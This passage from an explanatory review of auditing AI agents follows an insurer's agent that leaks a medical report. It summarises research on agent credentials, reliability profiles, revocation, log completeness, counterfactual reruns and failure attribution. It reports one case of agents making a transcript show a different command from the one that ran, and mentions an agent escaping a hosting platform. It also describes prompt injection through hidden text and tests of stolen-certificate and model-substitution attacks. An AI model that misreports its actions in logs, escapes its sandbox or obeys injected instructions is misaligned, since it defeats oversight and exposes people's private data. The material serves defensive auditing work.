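Many companies also lack a reliable way to identify which agent is calling. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. The repair firm might be able to tell from a shared key that the request came from the insurer, but not which of the insurer's agents sent it.

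### One request through Agent Trust Infrastructure

Nguyen and Husain designed Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI) for the federated tier. Each organisation puts a checkpoint in front of its agents. The checkpoint is ordinary software, so a persuasive message cannot change its decision. Suppose the insurer's agent asks the repair firm's agent when a customer's car will be ready.

1. **Exchanging keys.** Before the first request, each company sets up a certificate authority, a service that signs certificates for its own agents. The companies exchange the public keys of these authorities. No higher authority stands above them.
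2. **Issuing a certificate.** The insurer's authority signs a certificate containing the agent's identifier, organisation and role. The identifier is a hash of the agent's public key, so nobody can simply choose one. In the software that Nguyen and Husain released, the signed credential can also contain the approved model, the list of tools and the hash of the system prompt.
3. **Sending the request.** The agent signs its request and attaches the certificate. If the credential lists an approved configuration, the request must also include a signed report of what the agent is running now.
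4. **Checking the sender.** The repair firm's checkpoint confirms that the signature fits the identifier, that the insurer's authority signed the certificate, and that the certificate has not expired or been revoked. Each authority may sign only for its own organisation, so another member of the federation cannot issue a certificate in the insurer's name.
5. **Checking the configuration.** The checkpoint compares the report with the approved values and refuses the request if they differ.
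6. **Checking each action.** Whenever the repair firm's agent reads or writes a database to answer the request, the checkpoint applies fixed rules. Another organisation's request may read data but not write it, and nobody may submit the same transaction twice. A sensitive office may return only one record at a time.
7. **Logging.** The repair firm signs an entry for each permitted action, with the agent's identifier, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the details. Each entry contains the hash of the previous one.

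The checkpoint would allow the question about the car, which only reads data, but reject any upload, because uploads write data to another organisation. This would have kept the medical report from the repair firm, but also the photographs. The repair firm couldn't do business without allowing uploads, and the other rules would then give the checkpoint no reason to reject the wrong document.

A match in the fifth step shows the repair firm only that the agent is running the model, tools and prompt the insurer approved, because the insurer's own authority writes the approved values. The firm must still trust that the insurer chose sensibly. The comparison also doesn't cover the sandbox profile.

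### What the experiment measured

Nguyen and Husain tested ATI in a simulation of eight organisations with university-style offices, such as admissions and financial aid. Each organisation had five agents. They used two of the organisations to test 14 attacks, including a stolen certificate, a substituted model and hidden instructions in an adviser's notes.

The researchers wrote each attack in five ways and tried each version three times on five models, for a total of 75 trials for most attacks. The models were older or small: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first ran the trials without any checks, then repeated them after adding each layer of ATI. A panel of five models decided by majority vote whether each attack had been stopped.

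| Attack | Stopped without ATI | Stopped with all checks |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials | 20% | 100% |
| Substituted model | 0% | 100% |
| Altered system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Expired certificate | 54% | 100% |
| Repeated transaction | 15% | 75% |
| Order to change another organisation's records | 15% | 71% |
| Hidden instructions in data (prompt injection) | 51% | 52% |
| Combining private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |
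| **Average of all 14** | **43%** | **84%** |

The checks did not disrupt ordinary work. The agents completed 91% of harmless tasks without ATI and 92% with it, a difference of one trial in 90. All the checks for a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model usually needs.

The rise from 43% to 84% is harder to interpret because the average depends on which attacks the researchers chose. Containment reached 100% for eight of the 14 attacks, and ATI has a check written for each of those eight. Containment averaged 63% for the other six. Including more kinds of prompt injection would have lowered the average for the same system. For three attacks, the researchers tested only two configurations, one without ATI and one with the layer meant to stop the attack, and worked out the remaining values from how the checks operate. Across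 the 11 attacks they ran in every configuration, containment rose from 40% to 80%.

Some of the changes are noise. The share of malicious-insider attacks that failed dropped from 96% to 81% as the researchers added checks, although none of the checks should have made those attacks easier. Nguyen and Husain treat unexplained swings of 10 to 25 points as the noise level. Some early runs also contained empty replies from models, which the judges may have scored as real answers. Four of the five judges were also among the models being tested, although the judges agreed on 96% of their votes.

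The jump from 0% to 100% for a substituted model is much larger than the noise. The substitute, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the agent's job, so nothing in the conversation revealed the change. This is a good argument for checking the configuration separately. But the researchers had no access to the weights of a hosted model such as GPT-4o-mini, so for that model the check can only have compared names.

Prompt injection stayed near 52% because it leaves the certificate, model, tools and prompt unchanged. That figure is an average across models that varied widely: two never resisted the attack, and another resisted it 93% of the time. Newer models might do better or worse, but ATI would have little effect either way. The prompt injection result is the one that matters for the white text in the repair estimate.

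The rules for individual actions run in code, but each applies only when the agent makes the kind of call it describes. For example, the rule against repeated transactions looks for a transaction number, which some models left out.

### Believing the other side's report

The simulation ran in a single process, so no organisation had to trust a report from a machine that someone else controlled. It also did not check the configuration of agents that a request reached later.

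A more basic difference between the simulated experiment and the released software is which agent they check. In the experiment, the configuration check covered the agent about to answer, such as a registrar's agent whose model had been secretly changed. The released software checks the calling agent. Nguyen and Husain credit the check on the caller with stopping the substituted model, the poisoned tool and the altered prompt. But their results come from the experiment, so they show that an organisation can detect changes to its own agents, not how well it can detect changes to another organisation's.

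In the released software, the report about the calling agent comes from that agent's host, which for the insurer's agent is the hosting company. A dishonest hosting company could run a cheaper model and copy the approved values into every report, and the repair firm would see a match. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge this and suggest hardware-signed reports, but they have not built them. If the companies are honest, the software can still catch mistakes such as a careless update.

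### Stating what an agent may do

Even from a truthful report about the model and prompt, the repair firm learns little about what the insurer's agent is allowed to do, or what would stop it from doing more. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard document for this. An Agent Reliability Profile states that one deployment works reliably within a defined boundary, which has four parts.

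| Part of the boundary | What it describes | A possible entry for the insurer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy tier | How much the agent does without approval, from T0 (suggestions only) to T4 (no approval at the time of the action) | T4 |
| Operational design domain | The use, data, customers and jurisdiction | Repair claims for private cars in one country |
| Action classes | Which of twelve kinds of action the agent may and may not take | May read claims and write to repair firms; may not move money |
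| Control envelope | The limits around the agent | Sandbox profile version 7; portal token held outside the sandbox |

The Profile also names an accountable owner and lists the changes that would make it invalid. If the agent fails a minimum safety requirement, the insurer cannot issue a Profile, however well the agent performs on average.

A Profile can reflect behaviour that a hash of the settings would miss. At tier T2, a person approves every material action. If the approval log shows that reviewers accept everything within a second and never edit or reject anything, the deployment counts as T3, whatever its settings. One way to test the reviewers is to insert a harmless but wrong proposal now and then and see whether they catch it.

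The evidence comes in three levels. For a Level 1 Profile, the insurer compiles its own documents and settings without running the agent. For Level 2, it tests the agent in its own environment. For Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the tests. The four parts can have different levels, so the headline level is the lowest:

L = min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)

where the letters stand for autonomy tier, operational domain, action classes and control envelope. If an assessor had tested the sandbox but the insurer had only asserted the other three parts, the values would be 1, 1, 1 and 3, and the headline would be Level 1. The repair firm could still see the 3, but the insurer could not advertise the whole agent as independently verified.

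A Profile would have prevented the faulty upload only if the insurer had described the boundary precisely, because sending photographs and sending medical reports belong to the same action class, external communication. The insurer would have to add that the agent may not send any other customer data, and then test whether that restriction holds. Hsu and colleagues include a similar ban in their sample Profile for an agent that investigates financial crime.

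The proposal is a working draft from September 2026 and reports no trials. It does not yet show that two institutions would describe the same agent in the same way, which is its first criterion for success.

### What a platform can vouch for

Writing a full Profile for every agent on a large platform would be wasteful, because many of the limits on those agents are the same. According to Hsu and colleagues, the bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on one internal platform. A fault in such a platform could affect all of its agents without appearing in any individual Profile.

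Hsu and colleagues therefore suggest that the platform should have a Platform Baseline Profile. It sets a ceiling for every session that the platform hosts:

- No agent exceeds a stated autonomy tier without passing a defined approval step.
- Actions outside a stated list are impossible in the software, so the limit does not depend on agents or staff following a policy.
- No session can reach data outside its authorised context.

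The platform must also keep a permanent record of the limits that applied in each session. Its Profile covers only containment, so the hosting company would vouch that the insurer's agent cannot reach another customer's claims, but not that it handles the insurer's own claims competently.

The insurer's Profile would then cite the platform's Profile, including its version, and inherit its controls. An independent assessor could verify the platform once, at Level 3, while the Profiles of individual agents stayed at Level 1. The platform could generate most of the agents' Profiles automatically from its own records. The repair firm would have independent evidence about the barrier but would rely on the insurer's own claims for everything else.

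This arrangement helps an auditor narrow down what failed. If the agent had sent the claim file to an address that the platform's ceiling ruled out, the hosting company's claim would be false. If the ceiling allowed the upload, as it probably would for an approved page, the hosting company's claim would still stand, and the auditor would turn to the insurer's own Profile, the skill and the model.

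To apply this test, however, the auditor has to know which limits were in force that afternoon, and the platform itself writes the record of them. Hsu and colleagues list it as an open question whether session records can reliably show which permissions and safeguards were in effect.

The claim covers every session, so one counterexample refutes it. If another customer's agent escapes from the same platform to the open internet, the platform's Profile becomes void, and so does the Profile of every agent that relies on it, including the insurer's. This is harsh on the insurer, whose agent did nothing wrong, but reasonable because it may have been able to use the same gap.

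The rule also gives the hosting company a strong reason not to call an escape a breach. A single admission could void thousands of Profiles in one day, and many customers would rather not stop work. Someone other than the hosting company should therefore decide whether the ceiling held. Hsu and colleagues recognise that their design concentrates risk in the platform, and that testing a large population of hosted agents against determined attacks is still an unsolved problem.

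### Expiry and revocation

An agent may have changed since it was last checked. Hsu and colleagues give two sample Profiles, each valid for one month or until a material change to the model, tools or controls, whichever comes first. In their bank example, a supplier releases a new model version, which the Profile lists as an invalidating change, so the bank suspends the Profile pending new tests.

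That works when the supplier announces the change. If the AI company replaced the weights without changing the model's name, nothing would trigger the suspension. Hsu and colleagues mention a stricter alternative, in which a Profile lapses every few days unless somebody renews it with fresh information. This would limit how long a Profile could be out of date, but would require repeating some checks even when nothing had changed.

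Revocation withdraws a credential before it expires, for example because the agent's key has been stolen. In ATI, each organisation keeps its own list of revoked identities. The experiment tested only the simplest case, in which an organisation stops dealing with a compromised partner altogether. Adding the layer that includes this check raised the share of attacks stopped from 37% to 93%. In four of the five trials not counted as stopped, the judges had returned no verdict. Cutting off a whole partner is drastic, because the repair firm would lose all of the insurer's business over one bad agent. Nguyen and Husain did not test revoking a single agent, build a way to distribute the lists, or measure how long it takes to recover from a stolen key.

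Suppose a certificate lasts 24 hours and the repair firm downloads the insurer's revocation list every hour. A thief could use a stolen key for up to an hour after the insurer revoked it. If the download failed and the repair firm kept using its old list, the thief might be able to use the key until the certificate expired, up to 24 hours later. Shorter-lived certificates reduce this period, but the insurer's authority has to issue new ones more often, and the insurer's agents stop working if the authority is unavailable for long.

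A task may also continue after the news has arrived. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) makes this point about gateways, the servers that pass agents' requests on to tools. Reid and colleagues describe a company that mistakenly authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000 instead of $10,000, then corrects the limit while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Checking again immediately before committing would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period would have let the company cancel the deal.

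A cooling-off period does not help with leaked data. Once the repair firm has read the medical report, the insurer can ask the firm to delete it but cannot undo the disclosure.

An auditor needs to know whether the agent's certificate was valid on the afternoon of the upload and, if it was not, whether the repair firm could have known. The auditor cannot determine this from a list that shows only today's revocations. Each organisation would have to keep its old lists, signed and dated, and record when it received its partners' lists.

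### Disclosure to an auditor without publication

All these checks disclose some information about the agent or the organisations involved. A credential that lists the approved model and tools shows every partner that receives it how the agent is built. Nguyen and Husain add that certificates and logs may show who does business with whom, and that ATI lacks comprehensive privacy controls.

The simplest solution is to let an independent assessor see the details in confidence. Under Hsu and colleagues' proposal, no data has to leave the insurer for a Level 1 or Level 2 Profile. For Level 3, the assessor either receives the evidence or works at the insurer's premises. The repair firm sees the signed conclusion and has to trust the assessor about the details behind it.

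A commitment like the one FlashProve makes to a model's weights can stop the insurer from changing its configuration after the assessor has left. The insurer publishes the commitment, and after a dispute it gives the auditor the configuration and the random number that hid it, so that the auditor can repeat the calculation. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains the method using an insurance company that wants to keep its model private, and combines it with proofs that later answers came from the committed model. In its example workflow, however, the company sees the audit data before it commits to a model, so a dishonest company could prepare a model that does well on that audit.

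Sometimes a partner needs to check only one fact about an agent. Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent proving that it has sufficient funds without revealing its balance. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* describes a type of signature that lets an agent prove, without showing its list of tools, that a trusted issuer has signed the list. Producing the proof takes about 14.7 milliseconds and checking it takes 13.8. That is about 142 times as long as checking an ordinary signature, but still short compared with a call to a model.

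*Attestable Audit* (2026) moves the audit itself into a TEE. The audit program examines the secret software, and the hardware signs the result together with measurements of the program and its settings. The repair firm can then check which audit ran without seeing the software. The insurer could still show only the audits it passed, so the repair firm should specify in advance which audit it requires. The repair firm also has to trust the audit program, since a malicious one could produce a false result with a correct measurement.

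An auditor investigating an incident usually needs to read only a few events from a long log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that publishes only hashes and basic structure, and stores the full events separately, encrypted. An auditor who wants three events out of a thousand gets three keys, decrypts those events and compares their hashes with the published ones. But all the keys for a period come from one master key, so an auditor who obtained that key through a court order could read everything from that period, including other customers' claims.

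*PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, hides the details of each tool call behind a separate commitment, so the insurer could open the entry for the faulty upload without opening the others. The protocol also marks each record to show whether the agent or someone else determined its content, and the agent cannot change that mark. This would let an auditor distinguish the agent's claim that an upload succeeded from a confirmation by the repair firm.

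An auditor may be unable to open a log entry, because only the agent receives the random number needed to do so. If the insurer deletes that number, accidentally or deliberately, the log still proves that the agent made a tool call at that point, but nobody can use the entry to prove which file the agent sent. The insurer and its partners would need to agree beforehand that a third party keeps copies of these numbers and that the auditor, not the insurer, chooses which entries to open.

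## How does an investigator get from records to a cause?

Once the insurer, its suppliers and the repair firm have handed over their records, the auditor has to work out why the whole claim file went to the portal. By then, the hosting company will probably say that its sandbox worked, the software firm that its skill was sound, and the AI company that its model behaved normally. The auditor can't check these statements as they stand, because nobody has specified what "worked", "sound" or "normally" means.

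### What makes a claim checkable

Financial auditors avoid this problem by agreeing on their criteria before they open the books. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, applies the same practice to agents. A claim is auditable if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it (with the writer of each), and the rule for deciding. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. The hosting company's claim might then look like this:

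| Element | "Our sandbox worked", rewritten |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Sandbox profile, version 7 |
| Actions and period | Every upload by the insurer's agent to the repair firm's portal in the month of the incident |
| Records and writers | The portal's log (the repair firm); the harness's log (the hosting company); the report on the loaded profile (the server's chip) |
| Decision rule | The claim fails if the agent made one upload to a page that version 7 forbids. It holds if the portal's log is complete and every upload went to a permitted page |

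The rewritten claim is much narrower than the original. It ignores uploads to other addresses and the contents of the files.

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action followed a policy. The claim is **contradicted** if the records establish at least one violation. It is **supported** if there is evidence that the records captured every relevant action and each one complied. Otherwise it is **undecidable**, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it. Such a claim is easier to refute than to confirm, because one authenticated record of a violation is enough to refute it even when many other records are missing.

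In Zhao's invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The auditable version of this claim covers emails with attachments sent in March. A signed-in person must have approved each email's recipient and the attachment's hash before it was sent. The agent keeps its own log, a separate server logs the approvals, and a mail gateway logs the deliveries.

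| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings | Claim undecidable | The settings show what the agent could send, not what it sent |
| All three logs agree on an email's recipient and attachment | This email complied | Three separate writers agree, but the other emails still need checking |
| Somebody clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, the gateway delivered the email, and the server's complete log has no approval | Claim contradicted | The policy requires an approval on the server, and a click in the agent's own window isn't one |
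| No surviving record has an approval, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour | This email undecidable | The approval may have been in the lost log |
| The agent's signed log has three emails, and the gateway's has four | Fourth email undecidable | Somebody else may have used the agent's account |

Zhao derives three conditions for supporting such a claim. Every relevant action has to appear in a record that the agent's side does not write. If the policy requires approval, the approval has to specify the details that matter, such as the recipient and the file. And the auditor has to check separately that the log is complete and that nobody has altered it. The insurer might fail the second condition, because permission to "send documents to the repair firm" doesn't specify which documents.

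### How a signed log can omit an event

A short argument shows why Zhao separates completeness from integrity. Suppose the harness logs two permitted uploads, a and b, chains their hashes and signs the result:

c₁ = H(0 ‖ a), c₂ = H(c₁ ‖ b)

In one possible history, the agent made only those two uploads. In another, it also made a forbidden upload, x, which the harness never logged. The log, c₂ and the signature are identical in both, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. The only safe verdict is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

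Depositing c₂ with an outside custodian wouldn't reveal x, which was never in the log. Sequence numbers don't help either if the harness assigns them, because it can number a and b as 1 and 2.

Zhao's proofs assume that the agent's side may leave out actions but never invents them, and that independent writers record accurately. The first assumption is optimistic, because some of OpenAI's agents made a transcript show one command while a different one ran. An auditor should therefore be wary of declaring a violation based only on the agent's log.

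Investigators usually have no second record of what an agent did. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the harness wrote the record. It also asked models from three vendors and a panel of people to read records of five harnesses performing fourteen tasks. These readers could name the fault in up to nine runs out of ten, but the best of them noticed only half of the changes the researchers had made to the records.

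The researchers then had the sandbox keep a separate ledger of what passed between the harness and the model. An auditor could compare this ledger with the harness's record to find what the harness had left out or added. In a result Zhao cites from the same project, a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

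Like the records of NVIDIA's Sentry, a ledger in the sandbox would be better evidence against the agent than against the hosting company. The AI company could keep much the same ledger, because it receives every request to the model and sends every reply. The portal's log records what reached the portal. Neither the AI company's ledger nor the portal's log would show that the agent had also sent the file to an unknown address, so the auditor needs the network records too.

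### Narrowing down the possible causes

With independent records, the auditor can start ruling causes out.

| What the records show | What could explain it | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The portal logged an upload that the attested profile forbade | The profile was not in force, the program enforcing it failed, or the upload took a path round it | Whether a receipt ties the upload to that hardware report; the network records; whether the sandbox blocks the same request in a test |
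| The server loaded version 6 of the profile instead of version 7 | The hosting company loaded the wrong limits, or the insurer never sent it the new ones | Whether version 7 would have blocked this upload |
| The profile was in force and allowed the upload | Its author made it too broad, the skill was vague or altered, a document contained instructions, or the model chose badly | The skill's hash, everything the agent read, and the model's reply |
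| The model version differs from the approved one | The AI company or a routing service changed the model, which may or may not have mattered | Reruns with both versions |
| The model asked for two files to be sent, and the portal received the whole claim | The harness or the upload tool changed the request | The code of the harness and the tool |
| The portal logged an upload that is missing from the harness's log | The harness left it out, the agent went round the harness, or somebody else used the access token | The AI company's record of model calls; where the connection came from |
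| Nobody kept a record of the loaded profile | Any fault in the sandbox remains possible | Other traces of the limits, such as requests that the sandbox blocked that day |
| The server loaded version 6, and the skill asked for "the claim documents" | A joint fault, or one cause and one harmless mistake | Reruns with each mistake corrected alone, then with both corrected |

The first row also covers an upload that never passed through the sandbox, since an employee or an intruder might have used the portal's access token. Zhao would report the missing record as a failure of record-keeping, separate from the verdict on the sandbox.

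When several events remain, the auditor can arrange them in a chain. Pei (2026), in *AgentOps Observability for Failure Detection and Attribution*, an individual Internet-Draft, distinguishes the root cause, the events that pass the fault on, the event that exposes it and the event at which the system fails. If the vague skill was the root cause, the agent passed the fault on by choosing the whole file, the system failed when the portal accepted it, and the customer's complaint exposed the failure. Pei also separates observed evidence from what the agent reported about itself. The model's explanation of why it sent the file is a self-report, which Pei forbids treating as an authoritative account of what the model computed.

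Under one of Pei's rules, an agent that faithfully follows a faulty instruction only passes the fault on, whereas an agent that departs from a sound instruction causes the fault itself. This is sensible for clear instructions, but "the claim documents" is open to both readings. Pei's format also requires each diagnosis to name exactly one root cause and one responsible actor, with any others listed as contributors, which suits joint faults poorly.

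Experts often disagree about where a failure began. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes *MP-Bench*, for which three screened specialists independently marked the faulty steps in 289 records of agents working together. The specialists differed in up to about 60% of cases, sometimes because they disagreed about how the agents should have approached the task. For example, a specialist who expected the agents to search the web first could blame a different step from one who would have accepted writing code, even if both read the record correctly.

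### Why a mismatch isn't yet a cause

The auditor might find that the AI company changed its model two days before the upload. The change may have caused the error, but the old model might have sent the same file. Even if every hash matches, an approved component, such as a skill that was vague from the start, may have caused the error.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can distinguish a cause from a coincidence just by reading the transcript of a finished run. Their example is ActBench, a collection of 24,000 recorded agent runs, some of them under attack. Among the attacked runs they could classify, 84.9% of those that ended in an unsafe action had received the malicious content through a service's response, and the rest through local files, the agent's memory or tool descriptions. The benchmark's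 designers had used service responses as the route in 84.6% of the tasks, so nearly the same percentage would appear even if agents were no more trusting of services than of other sources. After adjustment for the type of attack and harmful behaviour, the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high for service responses, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02.

The insurer could make the same mistake. If nine out of ten faulty uploads involved version 2.3 of the repair skill, that would prove little if nine out of ten correct uploads did too.

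### Rerunning the task with one change

A better test is an executed counterfactual, in which the auditor reruns the task with one thing changed and sees whether the failure disappears.

1. Restore the situation just before the decision, including the files, the conversation so far, the running programs and the state of any random-number generator.
2. Let the agent continue several times without any change, to see how often the failure returns.
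3. Restore the same situation, change one component and let the agent continue again.
4. Compare how often the agent sends the whole claim file in the two sets of runs.

The reruns should use a copy of the portal, or they will send the medical report to the repair firm again.

To test the sandbox, the auditor replaces version 6 of the profile with version 7 and keeps the skill, model and documents the same. To test the skill, the auditor replaces "the claim documents" with "the photographs and the damage estimate" and keeps the rest the same. The auditor can test a model change only if the AI company makes the old version available, which it may no longer be able to do.

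Hidden text in the repair estimate needs more care, because deleting it also shortens the document. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four ways to alter what an agent has read or done. The auditor could remove the hidden instruction, replace it with harmless text of the same length, attribute the same words to a different source, or insert the instruction into a claim that the agent had handled correctly. Changing the source can have a large effect. In one experiment they cite, models corrected identical false statements 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the statements no longer appeared as the model's own earlier thoughts.

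The auditor should also start the rerun before the agent opened the estimate. If it starts after the agent copied the medical report into its outgoing folder, removing the hidden text from the conversation would leave the agent with a file it had no reason to have.

Reruns can also identify a cause outside the agent's latest decisions. In another study that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when researchers first reset the software to a correct state, but 36.5% when the agents had to continue from the state their earlier repairs had left it in.

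### How many reruns are enough?

A single rerun is rarely enough, since the model's answers vary. If the agent sends the claim file in one run out of twenty, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that twenty reruns will not reproduce the failure. It takes 59 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

To compare two versions of a component, the auditor needs roughly

n = 2p(1 − p)(2.8 / d)²

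runs of each, where p is the average failure rate of the two versions and d is the difference between their rates. This is a rearrangement of the formula Pakhomov and Nijkamp use to plan an experiment. The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Failure rate before and after the change | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 25 |
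| 60% and 40% | 98 |
| 55% and 45% | 392 |
| 5% and 0% | 153 |

The auditor can detect a major cause with a few dozen runs, but needs hundreds to detect a minor one or to find the cause of a rare failure. These figures are approximate, especially for rare failures.

The auditor could avoid this repetition if the model always gave the same answer to the same request. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this by resending identical requests to a model hosted by another company, using the same seed, the number that starts the random choices. None of the four pairs of answers they could compare matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Four pairs are very few, and the hosting service may have ignored the seed, but rounding differences on the servers would also make the answers differ. With a closed model, the insurer's auditor should plan to count failures over many runs.

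### Checking that the restored copy is faithful

A rerun is good evidence only if it starts from the agent's actual situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in an environment where tools fail at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed procedure so that the model could not introduce differences. They saved 24 situations, confirmed by hash that the restored copies were identical, and compared what happened next. The table shows in how many situations the runs differed.

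| Comparison | 5% of tool calls fail | 20% of tool calls fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the original run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Restored copy with the original run, after also saving the position in the random sequence | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The saved files did not record the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers. Every copy started from the same wrong position, so the copies agreed with one another but often not with the original. The hashes matched because they covered only what the researchers had saved. An auditor who compared only the copies would have concluded that the restoration was perfect.

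Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history to report a "replay certificate", a measured rate of agreement between restored and original runs. When exact agreement is impossible, as with most hosted models, the investigator would show that the two sets of runs have similar results overall. They found no such measurement reported for any of the earlier rerun methods they reviewed.

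The case for the certificate is good, but the experiment doesn't show how often a poor copy would lead an investigator to the wrong cause. Every run ended with the same result because the fixed procedure retried until it succeeded. A language model might react to a failed tool call by doing something else, but the researchers did not test one, and they have not run the larger experiment they propose.

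The hosting company may have no saved copy of the situation. In the same test, repeating the recorded steps from the beginning with the same seed reproduced the original run in all 24 cases. The insurer's auditor could try this with the harness's log if the log is complete and every outside service can return what it returned originally.

### When there are two faults

Changing one component at a time can mislead the auditor if two things went wrong. In one version of the insurer's case, the server loaded an old profile and the skill was vague. The upload happened only because of both problems, so correcting either one would have prevented it. In another version, the estimate contained hidden text and the skill was vague. Either problem was enough to make the agent send everything, so correcting only one would not have prevented the upload.

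| What the auditor corrects | Old profile and vague skill | Hidden text and vague skill |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The file leaves | The file leaves |
| Only the profile or the hidden text | The file stays | The file leaves |
| Only the skill | The file stays | The file leaves |
| Both | The file stays | The file stays |

In the right-hand column, neither correction makes any difference alone, so an auditor who tested them only separately would wrongly clear both. The auditor also has to test them together.

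Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, measures what such mistakes cost in a simulation of payment problems. Four financial systems receive messages about each order, and some messages arrive late, twice or not at all. An agent must decide, for example, whether to ship the goods. Sharma took orders that the agent handled correctly and introduced message faults that caused a loss, along with harmless faults as distractions. This produced 365 episodes, and in another 180 the agent lost money without any harmful message fault. The agents were three fixed procedures, not language models, so each rerun gave an exact answer.

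The table shows how often four of the methods identified the true cause.

| Method | One fault | Two faults, both needed | Two faults, either enough | Agent at fault | Reruns per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the agent's actions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70.5 |
| Repair one message at a time | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 8.4 |
| Find the smallest set of repairs that removes the loss | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
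| Divide the loss among all the messages | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 280.1 |

The method that changed only the agent's actions wrongly attributed every infrastructure fault to the agent, along with $114,383.40 in losses. Sharma points out that this failure was inevitable, because a method that can't vary the messages can't identify one as the cause. The dollar figure depends on how the simulation generates orders and faults.

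Sharma also splits each loss L into three parts. Let w be what happened, w₀ the same order with every message repaired, π the agent's procedure and π* the best available procedure that has no inside information. Then

L(π, w) = [L(π, w) − L(π, w₀)] + [L(π, w₀) − L(π\*, w₀)] + L(π\*, w₀)

The first bracket is the effect of the infrastructure, the second is the gap between this agent and the best one, and the last term is the loss that even the best agent would suffer. In one episode, a payment went through but the message confirming it was lost. The agent kept checking, never saw the payment and passed the case to a person, which cost the merchant $28.00. With the messages repaired, the same agent made no loss, so the infrastructure caused the whole $28.00 loss. The loss required two faults, the missing message and a reordering at the bank, and Sharma's method assigned $14.00 to each. The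 agent-only method concluded that the agent should have shipped the goods at once, even though it had no evidence of payment.

The parts of a loss can be negative. One hasty agent lost slightly less with faulty messages than with perfect ones, because a missing message sometimes stopped it from acting too soon.

Combinations of faults were fairly common. In a broader sample of episodes with infrastructure losses, the effects of repairing messages one at a time did not add up to the total in 27.8% of cases (95% interval, 23.3% to 32.3%). In 5.6% of cases, no repair of a single message appeared to help, although the infrastructure had caused the loss.

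These results are strong evidence that an investigation should be able to vary the platform as well as the agent, but weaker evidence of how accurate such an investigation would be in practice. Several methods got perfect scores because Sharma planted the faults and could rerun each episode exactly. The simulated infrastructure can also harm an agent only by giving it false or missing information. The simulation doesn't include failures that happen after the agent has made its decision, such as a sandbox letting a forbidden upload through.

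### Can a language model investigate?

Reading thousands of log entries is slow, so developers have tried giving the work to language models. Early results were poor. *AgenTracer* reports that leading reasoning models generally identified the responsible agent or step less than 10% of the time. These scores may be low partly because of how the models were tested. *MP-Bench* argues that earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer where experts would accept several, and reports that models' answers agreed well with experts' when each model was sampled repeatedly.

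Later benchmarks use reruns to establish the cause. *Who&When Pro* replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then introduces one error, which has produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes. Models seem to locate failures better when they have a method to follow. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* reports that its AgentRx framework located failures 23.6 percentage points more accurately than prompting alone.

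AutoTriage addresses a question close to the insurer's. When a coding agent fails a test, the agent may have made a mistake or the test may be defective, for example because its instructions are unclear or its environment is broken. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang gave a model the record of the failure and, in some versions, a sandbox where it could run the code and repeat the tests. They tried three models with three levels of access.

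They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate expected by chance. The best version, GPT-5.2 Codex with a full sandbox, reached 0.833, compared with 0.929 between people. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, these figures would correspond to about 92% and 96%. Another version of *Verifying the Verifiers* puts the result at 90% of human agreement, which is the ratio of the two kappas and does not mean that the model was right 90% of the time.

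Weaker models tended to blame the test and defend the agent with plausible arguments. An auditor who used such a model might wrongly blame the insurer's platform. Access to a sandbox helped some models more than others. Even the best result comes from coding tests where the investigator could examine the environment directly. An outside auditor often can't do that, and the insurer's suppliers may have reasons to withhold evidence.

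For *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a multilingual test of agents, human reviewers checked whether an automatic system had correctly blamed each failure on the agent, the translation or the program that marks the answers. They could also choose "undecidable". They agreed with 92.9% of the system's verdicts on consistent failures and 88.1% on intermittent ones, but with only 68% in Japanese, where they reassigned several supposed agent failures to the translation. The reviewers saw the system's verdict before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree.

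### Reports that already name a culprit

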